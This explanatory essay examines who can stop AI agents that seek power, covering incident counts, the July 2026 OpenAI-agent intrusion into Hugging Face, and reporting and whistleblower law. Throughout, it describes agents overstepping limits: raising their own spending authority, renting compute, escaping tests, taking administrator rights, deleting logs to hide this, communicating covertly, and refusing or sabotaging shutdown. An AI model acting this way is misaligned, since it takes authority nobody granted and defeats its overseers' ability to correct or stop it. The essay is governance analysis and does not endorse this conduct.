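# Who may stop an AI system that seeks to expand its own authority

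## What does it mean for an AI system to seek authority, and what does stopping it involve?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, such as a payment account or a command line, with little human supervision. Companies let agents write software, run servers and buy goods, and each job comes with some authority, such as passwords, a budget and a list of permitted actions. Occasionally an agent takes more authority than it was given, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone then has to stop the agent. That could be the developer (the company that trained the model and usually holds its weights, the numbers that make it work), the deployer (the organisation using the system in its own work), the cloud provider (the company that owns the computers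 the system runs on), a government agency or a court. These parties differ in what they can see, what they can switch off and what the law lets them do, and legislators have only begun to decide which of them should act when.

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy parts. The agent may compare quotes, place orders of up to $10,000 and pay for them from a company account, and the firm has told it to reduce late deliveries. One week it changes its account settings so it can approve orders of any size. It then rents computing power from a cloud provider in the firm's name to run far more elaborate delivery forecasts, and deletes the log entries for both the settings change and the rental. Deliveries improve, and the firm pays the cloud bill along with its other bills. No one outside the firm has been harmed so far, and nobody at the firm knows what the agent has done.

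### Power-seeking as conduct

Power-seeking is conduct by which an AI system gains or keeps access, resources, permissions or influence beyond what people gave it. The definition does not require the system to want anything. The purchasing agent qualifies because of what it did to the account, the cloud contract and the log, even if an engineer could prove that it has nothing like a desire.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, turned a definition of this kind into a test. They put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux server, gave them routine jobs, and looked for acts that went beyond what each job needed. One job is to create a user account that can only read log files. A model that creates the account and also grants itself unrestricted control of the machine has exceeded the job; a model that raises its own privileges because the job legitimately requires it has not. Azarm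 and colleagues sort the excess into five kinds:

- self-preservation, such as starting copies of itself on outside servers or altering its own off switch
- increased autonomy, meaning privileges that the job does not need
- resource acquisition, such as siphoning funds to buy cloud credits
- modification of its environment, such as disabling security monitoring
- concealment, such as deleting the history of its commands

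The purchasing agent's wider permissions, rented computers and deleted log entries fall under autonomy, acquisition and concealment.

Their test is what the task needs, while the definition above depends on what people granted. The two usually give the same answer. They differ if late deliveries really cannot be fixed with orders under $10,000, because then the agent needed the wider permission but nobody gave it. For a question about authority, what people granted has to take priority. The firm set the limit so that people would decide on large orders, and the limit would be useless if the agent could lift it whenever it got in the way. What the task needs is still a useful guide where the grant is vague, which is most of the time, since nobody writes down every file an agent may open.

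An AI judge flagged this behaviour in 51 of 2,800 test tasks, and human reviewers upheld 40 of those. After correction, the rates for individual models ran from zero to about 5.6%. These rates may be too high. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, and some of its score looked like confusion, because it would finish one job and start the next in the queue unasked. Under a definition based on conduct, though, confusion is no defence, since a confused agent with unauthorised access still has the access. The rates may also be too low, because Azarm and colleagues left refusals to stop out of the total. Partway through a run, they sent the model an alert, with the correct authentication code, telling it to abandon its work. GPT-5.2 refused in roughly 40% of runs and demanded signed credentials. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts as attempts at trickery. The researchers' definition covers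 resistance to termination, so those refusals arguably belong in the count. The test tasks were also short compared with the work of a purchasing agent, which runs for months, and the uncorrected rate was higher on longer tasks, at 8.7% where a model needed 16 to 20 turns against 1.0% where it needed five or fewer.

Other writers define the term more narrowly. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, adds that the conduct must arise from problems with the system's objectives. This suits his subject, but an accounts clerk cannot inspect a system's objectives. He also distinguishes power-seeking from harm. A misaligned system that runs an electrical grid may do a lot of damage without seeking power, but it is seeking power if it hacks into extra computers or resists its removal from the grid. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting runaway systems, reserves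 the label "power-seeking agent" for one that escapes its developer and gathers resources in ways that lead to significant harm. The purchasing agent has done neither. It is closer to a hybrid case in the same paper, an authorised system that begins to acquire unauthorised outside resources. A threshold of significant harm makes sense for studying catastrophes, but it is too late a point at which to stop a purchasing agent.

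Power-seeking can lead to loss of control, a separate condition in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. The manufacturer has not lost control of its agent, because an administrator who knew the facts could promptly close the agent's account.

A person who uses an AI system to gain power presents a different problem from a system that seeks power itself. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) studies one version, "agent resource hijacking", in which an outsider induces a company's agent to train the outsider's own model on the company's processors. The records might look the same as the purchasing agent's. Interpreting the act requires knowing who asked for it, who owns the resource and what purpose it served. If a buyer at the manufacturer had told the agent to rent those computers for his private business, the firm should investigate the buyer. In *The Law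 of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) gives an example from before AI agents. Volkswagen's diesel cars were programmed to cheat on emissions tests, but the scheme belonged to the managers and engineers who had programmed them.

An agent also isn't seeking power when people give it more authority. If the finance director had raised the limit, the agent would have the same power without having taken it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that organisations actually lose control this way, by giving it away one delegation at a time. They may well be right about the general pattern, but a lawful grant at least leaves a person who can answer for it and withdraw it.

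### Why more resources serve most goals

An agent told to cut late deliveries ends up renting computers because they help with forecasts, and they would help with almost any other instruction too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a supply-chain system much like the manufacturer's. Backup suppliers give it more options when something goes wrong, computers of its own speed up its responses, and a shutdown at a busy moment would disrupt deliveries, so acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown are good tactics for the goal it has. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) treats the idea mathematically, defining power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and tracing the tendency to seek it to symmetries that many formal decision problems share. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal assigns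 values to the four outcomes at random, the best policy avoids shutdown in three-quarters of cases, and that share grows with every option that staying on keeps open.

The mathematics concerns ideal policies, though, and trained models are not ideal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) called the empirical evidence weak and suggested that models of the time lacked the necessary goal-directedness. There is more evidence now. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task. He contrasts these with a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time, and he notes that nobody has base rates from real use.

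One well-documented case outside a contrived test is ROME, an experimental agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team introduced in *Let It Flow* (2025). During training, ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and began mining cryptocurrency. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, no prompt had triggered this and the assigned task did not require it.

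### The steps of a stop

A stop is any measure that interrupts an AI system, from removing one permission to shutting the system down fully. In practice, stopping a system involves at least seven steps, and a different party may control each, although the phrase "kill switch" suggests a single act by a single person.

| Step | In the purchasing case | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An unexplained cloud invoice or permission change catches someone's eye | Accounts clerk, cloud provider |
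| Report | That person tells somebody who can act | Clerk, cloud provider's security desk |
| Decide | Somebody judges whether the facts justify a stop, and how wide a one | Finance director, regulator, judge |
| Order | An instruction goes to whoever controls the accounts and machines | Head of IT, agency, court |
| Carry out | Somebody revokes the permission, closes the servers, blocks payments | Administrator, cloud provider, bank |
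| Review | Somebody checks whether the stop worked and whether it was justified | Auditor, court |
| Restart | Somebody lets the agent work again, on conditions | Often nobody in particular |

The ROME case shows that noticing something is wrong can be quite separate from knowing that an AI system is the cause. Alibaba Cloud's firewall first flagged the activity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*. The developers took it for an ordinary security breach and only later traced it to their own model, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

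Older industries deliberately divide the steps of a shutdown between people. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A worker who smells gas can therefore recommend a shutdown without knowing how to shut down a pressurised reactor safely, and the operator who does know may be in another building.

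Restarting a stopped system gets the least attention. After the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, airlines could fly it again once they had completed a list of required repairs, with no fixed date for its return. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Without such a rule, somebody at the manufacturer will probably switch the agent back on when orders pile up.

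### Four questions for any stop

Perez reduces the design of a stop to four questions: what people can interrupt, who may do it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. These questions are easy to answer for an escalator because anyone can see the trapped rider, anyone may press the red button, and pressing it is generally safe.

Stopping an AI agent first requires deciding what to interrupt. A model only produces output; a separate program, which holds the passwords, turns that output into orders and payments. The program is conventional software, so an administrator can stop it from buying anything by revoking its passwords, whatever the model goes on to write. Perez lists six places where someone can intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. Different firms control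 these places, and none of the six interventions can reverse a payment already made. Intervening at any one place is also only a partial stop. If the developer stops the model from answering, the program may continue with instructions it already has. If the manufacturer shuts down the program's server, the program can start again on another.

Developers' rules for their own models leave open which humans have the final say over stopping them. Microsoft AI's draft code of September 2026 forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown, or to expand their scope without authorisation. Under Anthropic's constitution, its Claude models should not undermine "appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI". An agent may still refuse a valid order or obey an invalid one. The models in SysAdmin refused a valid order because they doubted its source. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted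 its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. His remedy, which seems right, is to check the identity and authority of whoever gives the order through a mechanism that the agent does not run and cannot disable, so that the agent's opinion of the order does not matter.

A trigger is the event or evidence that permits or requires a stop. Harm is the obvious trigger, but the purchasing agent has not harmed any outsiders. The remaining evidence is an unapproved permission change, a strange invoice and a gap in a log, each of which could have an innocent explanation. Perez thinks this kind of slow drift, in which each step looks sensible, is the more common failure in realistic settings. It is hard to catch with a rule that requires a single alarming act. Pending bills list their own triggers.

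Stopping an AI system also involves deciding whose knowledge counts, which Perez calls "epistemic standing". Suppose the clerk thinks the cloud invoice looks wrong and the developer replies that its evaluations found the model safe. The developer knows far more about the model, but the clerk knows that nobody ordered any computers. Perez finds that under most current AI rules, the knowledge that counts comes from the regulated firm, which also has a financial stake in keeping the system running.

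### Standing, authority and ability

"Epistemic standing" is easily confused with legal standing, which is a person's entitlement to bring a particular claim before a court. Courts have their own tests for who has legal standing, and it lets a person be heard but does not give them the power to stop anything. Stopping authority is the legal or institutional power to order or carry out a stop. Ability is the practical means to do so, such as a password or access to the servers or the switch. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a related distinction between technical control, which concerns whether anyone can stop a system, and institutional control, which concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. They add that a stop authority nobody has ever used or tested "is a claim, not a fact".

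People with both the authority and the ability to stop something may still not do so. In February 2026, a man lay caught in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past, though any of them could have pressed the stop button and had the right to. He died ten days later.

In the manufacturer's case, no one party has all the authority, ability and knowledge needed to stop the agent. The cloud provider can close the rented servers, and its contract may well allow it to, but it cannot touch the purchasing account. A judge could issue an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, but would depend on an administrator to obey it. A rival supplier that lost business because of the agent's unauthorised orders might one day have standing to sue, but it has no means of switching the agent off. A supplier's sales clerk may notice that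 large orders no longer wait for a human signature, but has no power to intervene. The firm itself has the authority to stop the agent and could do so within minutes, but it does not know that it needs to because the agent deleted the log entries.

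## Who has stopped AI systems so far?

In most recorded cases of AI harm, nobody stopped the system while the harm was going on. The best count comes from Perez, who analyzed the AI Incident Database, the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative's public catalogue of harms and near-harms. His copy, from May 2026, held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers.

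The models classified whether an AI system was central to the harm in each incident, and this screen removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. The models also recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether somebody could have stopped it. Perez settled most disagreements by rules he had fixed before he resolved the full set, and he decided the hardest cases himself.

An apology, a later patch, a lawsuit or the withdrawal of a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, causing a scrape and some bruising, and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez records no stop. He does record one for Uber, which suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. It isn't obvious why the two cases should be classified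 differently, and a stricter reading of the rule would make stops even rarer.

Perez found no stop in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%. The other 241 divide as follows:

- Private organisations decided to stop the system in 76 cases. Microsoft, for instance, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began posting racist messages in 2016.
- Government agencies ordered 58 stops. California's motor vehicle department suspended the permit under which Pony.ai tested driverless cars in 2021.
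- Courts ordered 41, including one in Brazil that halted facial recognition on the São Paulo metro in 2022.
- Platforms and cloud providers cut systems off in 34 cases.
- A technical mechanism built into the system tripped in 32.

Built-in switches account for the fewest stops, although most of the technical research on stopping concerns them. The database probably undercounts them, since a cut-off that works in the first second is rarely reported. Among the court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human-rights grounds, and 13 on private claims. The agency figure predates the export-control directive of June 2026, after which Anthropic withdrew two of its models for all users.

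### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running, and classed none of them as impossible to stop. In 340 cases, somebody had a usable means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a means could have existed but did not, because either the authority or the technology was missing.

In 506 of those cases, the technical means to intervene existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make someone else use it. Perez's example is COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but the courts that heard challenges left it in use, and no other body was responsible for suspending it. In 126 cases, the technology was missing. In one, from 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras did not distinguish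 from a bright sky, and no technology available then could have detected the danger and braked in time.

Those proportions don't hold for agents. If they did, passing laws would be the main way to stop them. Perez counts driverless cars and patrol robots as agents, along with software agents.

| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
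|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an output or reacts to the moment | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agent | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

Perez reports the split between authority and technology for each kind of system. The counts for stopped systems and unused stops can be calculated from his totals and percentages.

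For agents, the authority to stop the system was missing in 5 cases and the technology to do so in 30. A regulator with full legal power over all 35 systems could have used it effectively in only five, because no one knew how to carry out such an order in the other 30. For a power-seeking agent, we therefore need to ask both who may order a stop and who must build and maintain a working way to carry it out.

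I would not put much weight on the exact ratio, though.

The 30 cases comprise 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and one other system. A driverless car's usual shortcoming is that it cannot recognise a hazard in time, whereas an administrator can revoke a purchasing agent's passwords today. Six software agents are very few to generalise from, and Perez, who had not planned this breakdown, labels it exploratory.

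The unused stops may matter more. Of the 82 agents that nobody stopped, 47 (57%) could have been stopped by someone with the means at hand, against 26% for the systems that only give an output or react. The manufacturer's purchasing agent, which the firm could stop if it knew the facts, would belong with the 47. The category's boundary is unclear, however. If an operator could have switched off its own system but had no duty to, one coder may call the stop available and another may say that authority was missing. The two models' codings differed on that boundary in 273 of the 972 cases. Where they differed about agents, Perez decided, so the figure of 47 depends a good deal on his judgement.

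Agents were also stopped more often than other systems, in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for the least autonomous kind. The difference remains when Perez controls for the type of harm. Institutions may be warier of autonomous systems, or those systems may be more dangerous, but his data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How far to trust the count

In 80% of incidents the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, and in 60% they agreed on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first judgement and 0.32 for the second. Perez notes that kappa gives low scores when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Still, 0.32 is low, because the split between authority and technology depends on the feasibility judgement, and he has no agreement figure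 for the split itself. He also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or high-stakes, and changed the answer in five.

The finding that most systems kept running is more reliable. Both models coded 677 incidents identically, without any intervention from Perez or his rules, and in 82.6% of those incidents the system was not stopped.

The finding that authority is usually what's missing depends heavily on a convention about deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of real people. Perez's rules class harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as a gap in authority, reasoning that victims mainly lack a legal duty of removal that works across borders. Both models cited this convention in 249 of the 506 cases classed as gaps in authority. Someone could reasonably class those 249 as technical gaps instead, because nobody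 can reliably screen such content before it spreads. Authority would then be missing in 257 of all 632 cases, or 41%, and would no longer be the main gap. Perez ran a milder test that reclassified only the 78 cases his tie-breaking rule had settled, and the share fell from 80% to 68%. The convention hardly affects the figures for agents, because only five agent cases were classed as gaps in authority.

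The database also includes only reported incidents. A firm that revokes an agent's access before any harm occurs has little reason to publicise it, so the true rate of stops is probably higher than 20%, though nobody knows by how much.

Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted a stop. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it in San Francisco. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept bringing up the same political topic in unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither case much resembles an agent defending its access, because the car may not have recognised the traffic stop and the first correction to Grok may just have been a poor one. Past incidents are therefore almost no guide to how well people could stop a capable agent that tried to keep running.

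### The Hugging Face intrusion

Perez's copy of the database ends two months before the best-documented case of agents exceeding their authority. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Two staff of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote the report with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test would be scored. They used other people's credentials and gained administrator rights that nobody had granted them. This is power-seeking by the conduct definition, even if their goal was narrow.

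OpenAI had the first chance to stop the agents. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in the test environment on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Its incident response leaders did not yet realize that the agents had been communicating with one another, and by the next day agents in the new runs were doing so again. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

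OpenAI therefore had the authority and the means to stop the agents in June, but its staff judged it unnecessary. In July they stopped part of the activity, then restarted the tests within two days without understanding what they had interrupted. This account comes from OpenAI alone. The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at its offices, but the company's investigation and remedies were outside their remit, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The account is probably reliable about what it includes, since it embarrasses the company that wrote it, but outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI left out.

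Hugging Face, the victim, acted next. It uses language models to sift its security alerts, and that system flagged the intrusion. On 13 July the company locked out the remaining agents and asked Modal, a cloud provider, to remove them from a customer's machine they had taken over. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

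When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* on 16 July 2026, it still did not know whose agents had broken in. The company said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and could not identify the model behind it. Its investigators had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell a victim studying an attack from an attacker. The investigators then ran an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on their own computers.

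Hugging Face ended the intrusion, but much of the attack had already stopped by then. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators were gone. METR doesn't know why, but it suspects that an outside process killed them, because the agents had not been discussing a point when many of them would run out of budget together. The largest interruption of the attack may therefore have been accidental.

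In the examples METR gives, the agents that Hugging Face cut off a day later resisted little. One concluded the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover. Another posted a note telling the others that a credential no longer worked. Three examples are too few to establish how hundreds of agents behaved, and METR's review ends on the day of the lockout.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unexpected activity inside their own systems, which they did not at first connect with the intrusion. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its response, and had seen an OpenAI server name in its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have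 a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange, a week after the lockout, as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity, but added that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Given the August chronology, that second claim seems to overstate OpenAI's role. The alert that led OpenAI to the connection came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and concerned activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

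The week in which Hugging Face did not know whose models had attacked it matters for any plan to give governments a shutdown power. Under a law like the AI Kill Switch Act, which a member of Congress introduced that same month, an official would have needed to know which company to order, and Hugging Face could not have told them. Hugging Face's lockout protected only its own systems, because it did not control the models or the computers they ran on. OpenAI's evaluations continued, and on 19 July agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some of these agents ran on a third model that was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

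Only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, and it needed time to do so. On 20 July, the day it traced the attack to its own agents, it blocked the evaluation from running and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July, OpenAI found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too.

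## Who can see the conduct and raise the alarm?

Someone with the right to stop an AI system needs to know what it is doing to use that right, but often the only people who can see part of its conduct have no authority to stop it. In the manufacturer's case, the accounts clerk, the cloud provider and a supplier each have some of the evidence. The firm will find out what its purchasing agent has done only if one of them recognises that something is wrong and tells somebody.

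### What developers see

Developers usually have the fullest records, especially of their own tests, but someone has to read them to find misconduct. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 existing transcripts of its own evaluations only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment and broken into the live systems of real organisations.

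OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, before the alert of 27 June, but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues report this from a September brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. A monitoring engineer normally reports to a manager, so what happens next depends on the company's own procedures.

In tests, some models have resisted shutdown or concealed what they had done. An agent's own account, including its explanation of why it needed a wider permission, is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. So is a clean log that the agent could have edited. Signs of misconduct in an agent's output are more informative than their absence. METR's investigators, for instance, learned much about the July attack from messages the agents had sent one another. The best evidence comes from records that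 the agent cannot alter, such as a bank's payment history, a victim's server logs, or the cloud bill that arrived even though the purchasing agent had deleted its log entries.

### When a developer must report

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires their developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the 24-hour rule and shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. New York's deadline also starts running once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident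 has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion.

The two laws define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way. It can be any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury (or, in California, to property loss)
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
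- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

Based on the public facts, the Hugging Face intrusion could meet only the last of these. The UN panel found that OpenAI's agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The exception for tests of deception might not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking. But OpenAI could dispute that the conduct showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The purchasing agent falls outside the definition because it deceived the firm that used it, not its developer. That firm has no duty to report under either law.

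A reporting deadline also does not shorten the time before discovery. In the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access happened in June 2026, and OpenAI knew of it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September. At least a month passed before OpenAI knew, and another 10 to 40 days before the government did. A 72-hour rule would have made the second delay much shorter. But a rule modelled on New York's would probably not have applied, because access to a government system is a critical safety incident only if it also meets one of the four tests.

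### Employees

An employee may know about an incident that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, including a missed incident report or a misleading public statement about safety. If the company has broken no law, SB 53 protects only "covered" employees for reporting a catastrophic risk. These are the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this group might include everyone with security duties or just a small safety team, and a court may have to decide.

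The threshold is also hard to apply. An engineer who finds agents granting themselves administrator rights would need reasonable cause to believe that this created a specific and substantial danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The Institute expects many people to keep quiet because they can't do that calculation. This seems likely, since it is rarely clear how much harm early power-seeking could cause.

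A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include the press. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that the company must exclude anyone the report implicates from these briefings. Quarterly briefings may help a board notice a pattern, but they could come too late to stop an attack like the one recorded on Hugging Face, which lasted only five days.

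If the company retaliates, the employee can sue for damages and an injunction. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. The Institute doubts that the smaller fine would deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protection from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The omission may matter less than it seems, because the Institute describes New York's general whistleblower law as broader than California's, covering contractors and dangers to even one person.

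In the EU, engineers, contractors and compliance staff can write anonymously to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox where they can answer follow-up questions without giving their names. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which prohibits retaliation, has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. But national laws implement the directive unevenly, and the information site artificialintelligenceact.eu advises people to seek guidance before they report.

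### Outside evaluators

SB 53 does not protect the contractors whom developers often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. It also does not protect outside evaluation companies, even when they help with a government investigation. This gap has mattered more since September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent employee-level access. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

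Embedded evaluators could watch a company for months, whereas the METR and Redwood researchers had only six days at OpenAI, after the damage had occurred. In California, however, embedded evaluators would see what employees see but lack their legal protection. An evaluator who lost access the day after warning the attorney general about a catastrophic risk would have no claim under SB 53.

Both commitments are voluntary and only weeks old. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing in October, concluded that in most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They also ask whether the evaluators are independent, meaning that the company neither pays them nor has authority over them, even if they work in its building. Perez wants evaluators and supervisory authorities to have an enforceable right to the evidence that would justify a stop. This would be considerably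 stronger than a pledge, because a company can withdraw access it granted voluntarily and has most reason to do so when the evaluators find something serious.

### Deployers and victims

A deployer can see its own accounts and a victim can see the damage, but neither usually sees inside the model. Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 85*), any person or company with grounds to think someone has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. The AI Office itself takes complaints about the systems it supervises. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, these are systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

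The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model developers. For the most advanced models, those duties include assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 89, only downstream providers, the firms that build AI systems on another company's model, may complain about breaches of these duties. They must explain why they qualify and give reasons and evidence for the complaint. The software firm that built the purchasing agent could therefore complain about the model's developer, but the manufacturer that uses the agent could not.

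A victim, such as a company whose servers an agent has broken into, may hold better evidence of the model's conduct than any downstream provider and still be unable to complain that the developer failed to control the risk. Downstream providers know more about how the model is supposed to work, which is a reason to hear them but hardly a reason to exclude everyone else. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) also allows complaints only about providers that have placed such models on the EU market. It is unclear whether that would cover a research model still under test, like those in the July attack.

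### Regulators and the scientific panel

Regulators mostly see information that they demand or that others send them. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office used its power to demand information from model developers for the first time. Mondaq reports that the Office asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of released models, and that the Commission has not named the companies. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself. It may also interview company staff, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, and is adding 38 people to do the monitoring.

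The AI Office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. Under *Article 90* of the EU's AI Act, the panel may formally warn the AI Office, through a "qualified alert", if it has grounds to suspect that a model meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk or creates some other specific danger on an EU-wide scale. Because suspicion is enough, the panel does not have to wait for harm or prove that a developer broke a rule.

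Getting the votes is harder, since an alert needs a simple majority of the members, or 31 of the 60, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). With the support of a third of its members, the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse. If it does, the experts might have to vote with little more than public information. This procedure could work for a risk that builds over months, but it would probably have been too slow for an attack like the one in July.

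### What the recipient must do

| Alarm | Recipient | Recipient's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's incident report in California or, from 2027, New York | State office | Review it |
| Incident report from the public in either state | Same office | None, though it may review the report |
| California employee's report of a catastrophic risk | Attorney general, federal authority, manager or colleague | No clear duty for officials to intervene if nobody broke the law |
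| EU whistleblower's report | AI Office | Give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases |
| Article 85 complaint | National authority or AI Office | Take it into account in supervision |
| Article 89 complaint | Commission | Examine it |
| Article 90 alert | AI Office | None, though the Commission may investigate |

No recipient in the table is required to decide by any date whether somebody should stop the system, and some could not order a stop. The Institute for Law & AI finds that California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and Perez finds that state AI laws generally impose duties to report, assess or disclose without giving anyone the power to interrupt a system. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, so it could act on a report it received.

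Outsiders will find it hard to check whether the recipients act on incident reports, because both states exempt the reports from public records requests. In California the reports may go to legislators and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) notes that even those copies may omit whatever companies call trade secrets. Some secrecy is justified because a report may describe a weakness that other attackers could use. But the public will get only an annual, anonymised summary, which may come too late to warn another developer whose agents are behaving the same way.

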